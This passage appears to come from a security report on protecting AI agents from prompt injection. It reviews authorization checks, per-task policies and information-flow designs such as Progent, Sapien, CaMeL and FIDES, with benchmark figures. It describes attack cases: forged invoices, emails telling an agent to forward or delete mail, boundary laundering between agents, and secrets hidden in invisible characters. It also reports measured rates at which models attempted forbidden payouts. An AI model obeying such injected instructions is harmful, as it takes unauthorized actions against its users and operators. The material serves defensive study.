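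The same tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. Many programming languages have a special numeric value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results. A comparison such as "NaN is greater than 100" is always false, so an amount of NaN passed. The current version requires the amount to be finite and within the range, so it rejects NaN.

In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test with two cheaper models.

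Because the function is deterministic, these trials are mainly a search for programming errors. A longer search or a more inventive attacker might find another error. The ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often the check would interfere with ordinary business, for instance when the shop has changed banks and nobody has updated the policy.

### How often models attempt such calls

An authorization check matters less if models rarely propose forbidden calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion sweep of 27 models that measured how often they do. The attempt rate is the share of trials in which a model tries the unauthorized action, whether or not anything stops it. The injected text presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models.

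Individual models varied widely around these averages. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt in every trial. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro never did and GLM-5.2 did in about 9 per cent of trials, but others had high rates. The sweep gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. "Cheaper" refers to a model's price and suitability for heavy traffic, so the result doesn't show which models companies actually use.

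Separate tests compared this task-related wording with a cruder injection that asked for the same action. With the task-related wording, Mistral Large's attempt rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459, and GLM-4.7's rose from 0.283 to 1.000. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, also made more attempts in English, but it made fewer in Spanish. These tests used one author's scenarios, one way of delivering the injected text, and single-turn conversations.

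ScopeGate's decision doesn't depend on these rates. In a simulation of a payment service on WhatsApp, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the forbidden payout in all ten trials, and the function blocked it every time.

### Who writes the policy

An attacker's email can change the account number that the model proposes, but not a list that the operator wrote and the model can't edit. If the model also supplied the list, the same email could add the attacker's account to it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy content that comes from a model, even indirectly. The ban covers lists that someone drafted with a model beforehand, as well as model-derived values loaded at the start of a session and updates fetched while the agent works.

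It is easy to overlook that an attacker can influence a check indirectly, by changing the data it relies on. Suppose the wholesaler's check takes its approved accounts from the supplier records, which the agent can edit. Instructions in a hostile invoice could get the agent to "correct" a supplier's bank details and then pay the invoice. The payment would pass the check because the attacker's account would now be on the approved list.

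A fixed list works for a payout account, which rarely changes, but not for tasks whose details nobody knows in advance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. The request contains neither the name nor the amount. A policy written beforehand for all tasks must either allow payments, so that an attacker could trigger one even when the user only wants her inbox summarised, or forbid them, so that the agent can't make the refund.

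Researchers have tried two ways to fit the policy to the task. One works out which permissions the task needs from the access scopes that services already publish. The other has a language model draft a policy from the user's request before any outside text can influence the model. The second method breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule, but it still serves part of the rule's purpose if the drafting model never reads the attacker's text.

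### Permissions calculated from OAuth scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take the first approach. A service such as Google Calendar publishes the operations that each OAuth scope allows. MiniScope arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, in which one scope stands above another if it allows all the same operations and more. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

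minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if scope v is chosen and 0 if it isn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached by more than one route through the hierarchy.

The user then approves any new scopes once, for the session, or permanently. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it after replying. Deleting the email requires full access to her mailbox, so MiniScope prompts her to approve that access, and she can refuse.

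MiniScope doesn't check argument values. If the shop's owner had approved a scope for changing payout details, MiniScope would allow a call containing the attacker's account number. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee, along with attacks that use a different tool within an approved scope.

The evaluation measured how small the permissions were and how much work the system caused, but not how many attacks it stopped. The system added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use with synthetic requests, 18 to 60 per cent of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautiously the simulated user answered. When language models chose the scopes instead, the best commercial models found the smallest sufficient set only 70 to 83 per cent of the time.

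The calculation also showed that some real products had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, including deleting mail, although its only advertised function was reading, for which 32 operations were enough.

When several sets of scopes would cover the plan, MiniScope chooses the set whose scopes allow the fewest operations. It would choose a scope that allows three operations over one that allows ten, even if the three include deletion and the ten only read. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether several sets could tie for the fewest.

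### A policy drafted for each request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write rules that do cover argument values. Their example begins with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. From the request alone, the drafting model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service. The drafting model proposes rules that allow reading mail and sending Slack messages.
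3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the drafting model limits messages to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The drafting model reads outside text after the first step, so an attacker could try to get it to loosen the policy. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

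A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. The change in step 3 meets this condition. The change in step 2 doesn't, so it needs approval from a person or from a rule set up beforehand. If the hostile email persuaded the drafting model to allow outgoing mail, that change would need approval as well.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because the task's permissions allow that choice.

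In these trials, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so the results measure how well the model drafted policies rather than testing the solver's guarantee. The initial policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, which keeps the reviewer's work manageable.

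*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results could cause an update to relax them. The solver in Progent's current version flags any such change, so the remaining danger is that a person approves it. Muruaga avoided the problem of policy drafting by testing Progent and the gateway from *Bounded Agents* with hand-written policies. No attack succeeded against either system, and the two completed similar shares of the banking and workspace tasks while under attack.

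### Permission that nobody used

An attack can fail because the agent's model ignored it, even though the policy would have allowed the resulting tool call. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) remove this effect in *Ajar* by presenting each defence with calls that the agent never made. For every AgentDojo task, they generate calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, and record which ones the defence allows.

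In one task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and raise a standing order for rent to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but it would also have allowed a change to 0.01. Both calls use the same tool on the same standing order, and a standard test counts the task as a success if the agent writes the right amount.

The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 making each defence's decisions. The second column weights the unneeded calls by the harm they could do, so an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as a harmless read.

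| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Benchmark attacks allowed | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges each call | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | Down 3.4 |
| AC4A, a policy written once for each task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | Down 35.1 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | None |
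| Permission Assistant, a model that predicts what the user would permit | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | Down 11.3 |
| List of the exact argument values each task needs | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |

A fifth defence, CaMeL, tracks where values came from. Sharma and colleagues built the two lists as reference points from the benchmark's own solutions, which no real operator would have. Much depends on the arguments, since 99 attacks were still possible with a perfect choice of tools but only one with a perfect choice of argument values.

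Progent allowed 5.6 per cent of attacks in Sharma and colleagues' test, compared with the 1.0 per cent that succeeded in Progent's own evaluation. The two experiments used different models and also measured different things, since Sharma and colleagues count every attack that the defence would permit. The table may also understate how strict Progent becomes during a task, because they scored each call at the earliest point where it could occur. When they scored calls at every step, Progent allowed 3.4 per cent of the weighted calls.

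AC4A, Progent and Permission Assistant differ too little in leakage to be ranked on it, though their effects on usefulness clearly differ. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27 per cent of the labels that marked a call as needed or not. The rest follow from rules that Sharma and colleagues chose.

### Rules that depend on earlier results

A precise policy for the refund has to refer to data the agent hasn't read yet. Sapien, a system from Google researchers, supports such policies. A model drafts the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, specifying the order of calls and how a value in one call must relate to the result of another. Here, the agent must first list last week's transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only the amount that person sent.

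Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as "do the tasks on my TODO list". For these, Tiffany and colleagues leave part of the policy blank, and the drafting model fills it in after the agent has fetched the list. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore influence that part of the policy. They defend this choice by arguing that the user asked the agent to obey the list, so whoever writes it is giving the instructions.

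They assumed the attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. For Toolathlon, they wrote attacks that used the same tools as the task.

| Measure | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks prevented, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
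| Toolathlon attacks prevented, Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tasks | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon attacks prevented, four models on 20 tasks | 23–35% | 63–85% |

Agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without any policy, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4 percentage points of the rate without a policy. Some failures occurred because the model drafting the policy guessed at data it hadn't seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". The slowdown was a larger drawback. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

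More than four-fifths of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of text, which fixed rules can't judge. Usually the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as a false statement in a report it was supposed to produce. A policy can require that an email go to Alice, but judging whether the email summarises a document faithfully requires interpretation. Sapien can pass such questions to another model, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

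Vague requests also produce loose policies. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if the user asks for a reply to Bob and two people called Bob have written, the policy allows a reply to either. Broad tools cause a similar problem, because checking the arguments of a tool that runs Python programs would require working out what each program does.

Forged invoices are even harder to block. If the finance manager asks the agent to pay the invoices that are due, a policy can require each payment to match an invoice that the agent has read. A forged invoice with a stranger's account number would meet that requirement. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) ties authorization more closely to the request by having services accept only the operations and values that the user's task implies. But Surapani and colleagues caution that deriving those limits from a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request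 could produce wider limits than the user intended.

### Combining fixed and drafted rules

An operator can combine a fixed policy with one drafted for each task. Shi and colleagues let operators write generic rules that take priority over the drafted ones. The wholesaler could permanently forbid payments to accounts outside the supplier records, provided the agent can't edit those records. A drafted policy could then limit Friday's payments to that week's invoices. If the drafting model made a mistake, the agent might pay the wrong supplier, but the permanent rule would still block payments to accounts outside the records.

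In Progent, the drafted policy never applies to a call that the operator's fixed, generic rule explicitly allows. If the wholesaler wrote "allow payments to accounts in the supplier records", the agent could pay any supplier at any time, even when the manager had asked only for a summary. The rule should instead forbid payments to all other accounts, so that the drafted policy still determines which suppliers the agent may pay.

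## Restricting an agent that has read untrusted content

A forged invoice can pass a policy written for the task, because the policy doesn't check who wrote the invoice. Other designs make an agent's privileges depend on whose text it has read. The simplest is the rule David C quotes, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes.

### What the rule forbids a mail assistant

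*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an assistant that can search its user's mail and calendar and send messages for her. A stranger can affect her mailbox only by sending her an email, which shows her some text. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the rule therefore lets it show her text, but not open another message, search the calendar, delete anything or write to anyone in her name.

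This affects three ordinary requests:

- **"What is the current status of Project A?"** The assistant has to stop after the first message from an outsider, because that outsider has no right to read the others.
- **"Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation."** The assistant can send the notices only if it can work out who the collaborators are without reading anything an outsider wrote, such as the text of a meeting invitation.
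- **"Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting."** The rule forbids this completely, because the assistant must read the sender's message before it searches the mailbox and replies.

Few people would use such an assistant. David C's own advice is milder, and amounts to keeping privileged tools away from a model that reads mail from random outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise restrict only actions with harmful side effects. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger such an action. Under this rule, the assistant could read all the mail about Project A and summarise it, provided the summary can't leak data through an embedded link. It still couldn't send the reply in the third request on its own.

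### Two rules of thumb

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) therefore advises against ever combining the three.

The trifecta concerns only data theft. In Willison's example, an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from her inbox. An assistant with no way to send anything out can't forward the messages, but it can still delete them. The wholesaler's agent could pay a forged invoice without leaking any data.

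Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such actions by widening the third property. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of the following: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, for instance from a person who approves its actions. Deleting a message changes state, so the rule applies to it. Meta works through the options for a mail bot, and each leaves some harm possible:

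| What the bot gives up | Meta's version of the bot | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | An attacker who takes over a friend's account can still reach it |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment | It can still send spam |
| Free communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It can send a colleague a false request, or the person may approve without reading |

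The false request could do serious damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a message that appears to come from the user and asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answers.

Both rules are useful in a first review because a team can apply them to a list of tools in a few minutes. But they don't distinguish an email to the user's manager from one to a stranger, or an account number in the company's records from one in an invoice.

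### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but a hostile request can still pick an action from the list |
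| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate run of a model reads each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles outside text only as named variables, and a second model with no tools reads it | Change what the variables contain |
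| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the second model | Change the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply, if it is in the data that stays |

For example, suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can alter the body of the email.

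Fixing the plan protects the recipient in this case because the user named him. It doesn't help if the agent has to look the recipient up in a document that an outsider can edit.

### Sending Bob his file with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was built for that situation. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The system works in four steps:

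1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others carries their labels along.
3. When the program needs to extract something from outside text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never sees.
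4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = get_file(name)
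send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The address and the name both come from the notes, so both count as untrusted if outsiders can edit the notes. Suppose the policy allows an email only to an address the user already trusts, and only if its owner may read the attachment. The outcome depends on what the notes contain:

| What the notes contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob's usual address and the right document | The agent sends the document |
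| An added instruction to forward the whole inbox | Nothing happens, because the program has no such step |
| An attacker's address in place of Bob's | The interpreter stops the email or asks the user |
| The name of a different document that Bob may also read | The agent sends Bob the wrong document |

In the third row, the dual LLM pattern without the labels would run the program as planned and send the document to the attacker. But the labels can also inconvenience the user, because if Bob is a new contact, the system has to ask about his genuine address too.

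The capabilities in CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") are labels that describe a piece of data. Unlike Hardy's references, they don't grant rights, so holding a labelled address doesn't allow a program to send mail to it. CaMeL is closer to the influence tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed for programs that capabilities don't protect.

That tracking is hard to get right. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several leaks in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, if a program branches on a secret account balance and changes a variable in only one branch, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that branch runs. When it doesn't run, the unchanged variable still reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL treats it as public, so it can trigger an email. Another leak arises because ordinary code outside the interpreter reruns failed programs. Whether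 the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language without these leaks and proved its guarantee with the proof checker Lean. The agent runs on the same interpreter they proved correct, so the proof applies to the code in use.

### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers have tested most of these systems on the AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its tools read and change simulated data in office, Slack, travel and banking environments. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each environment also has attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and the benchmark inserts the attacker's text at set places in the environment's emails, files and web pages.

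The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The first version had 629 pairs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that has 949 because its workspace environment includes more attacker goals. Ordinary code then checks the simulated data to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. A language model doing this check might itself follow the injected text.

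AgentDojo measures the share of tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add attacks designed against each new defence. Many evaluations instead use the standard attacks, so an attack success rate of zero shows only that those attacks failed.

### What the label checks cost

Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL, with its policies off and on, to Randori, an agent written in their own language. They ran each of the 16 user tasks in AgentDojo's bank three times.

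| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

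On these figures, CaMeL's policies don't seem worthwhile, because they stopped only the last few attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Most attacks failed even without the policies because the planning model never saw the attacker's text. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible program for the user's task would contain.

But the benchmark probably understates how much the policies help. Its standard attacks mostly try to make a model do something new, which has no effect when the program is fixed. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would instead try to change a value, like the address in the meeting notes, and only the policies guard against that.

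Other systems also complete fewer tasks when their checks are on. *SPA* (2026), which also plans first and then checks labels, completed 53.0 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without the checks and 29.0 per cent with them, while the attack success rate fell from 0.4 per cent to zero. Garby and colleagues report that a system called TypeGuard completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, and that CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

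Randori avoids most of the loss through endorsement. The model writes the program before it reads any outside text, and as it does so it can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for particular uses. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the program can endorse the details in that file. Without endorsement, Randori with MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 of 48 tasks instead of 31. However, whoever controls an endorsed file can choose the payment. Both successful attacks on Randori worked this way.

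### FIDES and a planner that can look

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels values but doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its planner is a model that calls tools and reads the results in the usual loop. Whenever a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see the trusted parts of the result.

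Each label records who may have written a value and who may read it. If z is computed from x and y, then

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both, but anyone who could write to either report might have influenced the summary.

FIDES has two basic policies. It allows a consequential call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it, and it allows the agent to send data only to people who may read that data. A company can require one or both for each tool, and can apply the first to only some of a tool's arguments. For example, it might require that no untrusted text influenced the choice of a message's recipient, but let the body include text from the web.

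The planner may open a variable if it needs to, but that lowers the trust level of everything it does afterwards. A safer option is to have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the variable. When a user asks the agent to check her latest emails and create a calendar event if anyone wants a meeting, FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails, whose text goes into a variable.
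2. It has the quarantined model say whether the emails contain a meeting request, with yes or no as the only possible answers.
3. It looks at the answer. If this is yes, it has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants into a second variable.
4. It passes the second variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A stranger can get a false meeting scheduled this way but can't get the agent to delete the calendar, because a yes or no can't carry that instruction. The company has to decide whether a yes or no from an untrusted email is safe enough to act on. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how well the restriction works.

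With its policies on, FIDES allowed no genuine attacks in those tests. An ordinary agent without checks allowed 152. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
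| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent with label checks added, except on travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41 to 68 per cent, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o rather than the design of FIDES. The loss was still large compared with an agent that had no checks.

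### Is the loss as large as it looks?

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons unfair. Many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action, so the tasks an unprotected agent "completes" on a benchmark would involve many interruptions in practice. An agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't establish that a call complies with the policy. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes, and how many tasks it completes without any.

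Basic label checks cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, an agent from the same paper, adds to FIDES by telling the planner the policies, so that it can avoid opening a variable too early. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten chores, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls, but then has to notice if one of the chores is hostile. The experiment assumed that people approve every request on a harmless task, so it counted interruptions and didn't test whether anyone would catch an attack.

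This is a good reply for companies that would otherwise have a person confirm every payment or email. It is less convincing for companies whose agents already act without asking, because for them the blocked tasks are a real loss.

More capable models also lose less performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent directs four others. They used CaMeL with no security policies, so any loss came from having to write the program in advance. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

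### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Most of the remaining failures in that experiment happened because something the agent learned during the task required a step that its program didn't contain. An ordinary agent can add a tool call at that point, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on the data. It does in only 5 per cent of workspace tasks and 10 per cent of travel tasks, but in about 43 per cent of Slack tasks and 44 per cent of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

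Designers can sometimes anticipate the situations an agent might meet. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Before the agent sees the screen, the planning model writes a program with loops and branches for those situations. Hostile text on the screen can influence which branch the program takes but can't add a new one.

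That protection depends on which branches the program contains. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planning model sometimes solved this by writing a program with a branch for every tool, which let an attacker choose the tools through the file's contents. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded that the separation of the two models should have stopped. An auditor should therefore check how much an untrusted value can select in the generated program, as well as whether the planning model saw that value.

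Better planning can't make a task safe when the user has let whoever wrote a file decide what the agent does. A company can avoid such tasks, limit who may edit the file, or have a person approve the agent's steps.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One directed the work, one queried a database and one sent notifications. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

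The first two agents behaved correctly because neither planning model saw the instruction. But the directing agent's program inserted the summary into a sentence that asked the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text became trusted when it crossed from one agent to another.

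Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two fields. The first holds instructions for the receiving agent's planning model, and the second holds values that keep their labels and are hidden from that model. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the directing agent has to write, for example, "send the attached summary to Julie" and put the summary in the second field.

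They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each figure below:

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

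Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The extra protection caused a fairly small further drop in the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, averaging 3.2 percentage points.

The last row shows that AgentDojo's standard attacks have become too weak to test a defence on some current models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune, citing a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore depends more on its design than on its score. Multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's interpreter, including the leak through branches, and its guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent.

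### Attacks that change only the content

None of these designs can tell whether a text is true. If the user asks for a summary of her emails, a hostile email can get the quarantined model to write a misleading or empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person through an approved call. FIDES could block this by requiring every argument to be trusted, but then it couldn't send summaries of outside mail.

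The altered text can also contain secrets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reply to an attacker's email that hides confidential information in invisible characters, which a user checking the draft would probably miss. If labels record who may read each value, the interpreter can detect that part of the reply came from a document the recipient may not read. A system that tracks only whether values are trusted would let the reply through.

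Payments are harder to protect. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to use for a payment. The same case appeared in CaMeL's evaluation, and its designers say it is not among the attacks they set out to stop. Garby and colleagues found that four independent systems failed on much the same few AgentDojo cases, some of which weren't real attacks. In one, the benchmark counted an attack as successful because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word. They conclude that these cases show a limit of tracking where data came from, rather than a weakness in any one system.

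In defense of these designs, a human clerk could fall for the same forged invoice. Companies already guard against this by comparing invoices with records that the sender can't change, and labels make it possible to enforce that comparison. Besides limiting payments to accounts in its supplier records, the wholesaler could require each amount to match a purchase order entered by its own staff. The agent could then read a forged invoice without being able to pay it. An invoice with no purchase order, such as one for an emergency repair, would have to wait for the finance manager.

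## How far to rely on the model's refusals and the user's approval

The purchase-order check stops a forged invoice even if the model treats the invoice as genuine. Many companies have no such check and rely on the model to ignore a stranger's instructions, or on the user to refuse when the agent asks permission for something odd. Both safeguards work much of the time, but a company that depends on them needs to know how often they fail.

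### Can anyone repair a model?

David C, writing for the NCSC in December 2025, argued that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model. Parameterised queries, for example, completely fix SQL injection. The web application sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains. He sees no equivalent for a model, and so calls it "inherently confusable". At one point he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere he says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was.

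The stronger claim doesn't follow merely because instructions and data share one channel. A compiler also reads commands and quoted text as one stream of characters, but it doesn't run the quoted text, because fixed rules determine where a quotation starts and ends. An agent's runtime can similarly mark outside text with special tokens that outsiders can't type. But inside the model, the mark is just another input to a calculation with billions of trained values. Training makes the model more likely to ignore commands in marked text, but nobody has proved that it will always ignore them.

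After a stranger's command, a model's likeliest continuation may be to carry on with the user's task, and in many current models it usually is. Predicting the next token therefore does not by itself make a model obey the command. How often it obeys depends on its training. Because only training separates instructions from data, there is no guarantee that the model will ignore the command.

A future design with separate inputs for commands and data might provide a guarantee, but it wouldn't make every deputy safe. Data must still influence what the agent does, as when it uses a recipe to write a shopping list or an invoice to make a payment. A forged invoice may contain a false account number and no instructions, so even perfect separation wouldn't stop it.

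"Inherently confusable" therefore describes the model better than the whole agent. The wholesaler can't make its model immune, but it can keep a confused model from reaching the payroll file. David C similarly advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit that harm with safeguards that don't use a model. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

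### The case for training

Developers train models to put the operator's standing instructions first and the user's next, and to treat a command inside a document or tool result only as information. The label checks in CaMeL and FIDES block many legitimate tasks, whereas a well-trained model can read a stranger's email, ignore any command in it and still do what the user wanted.

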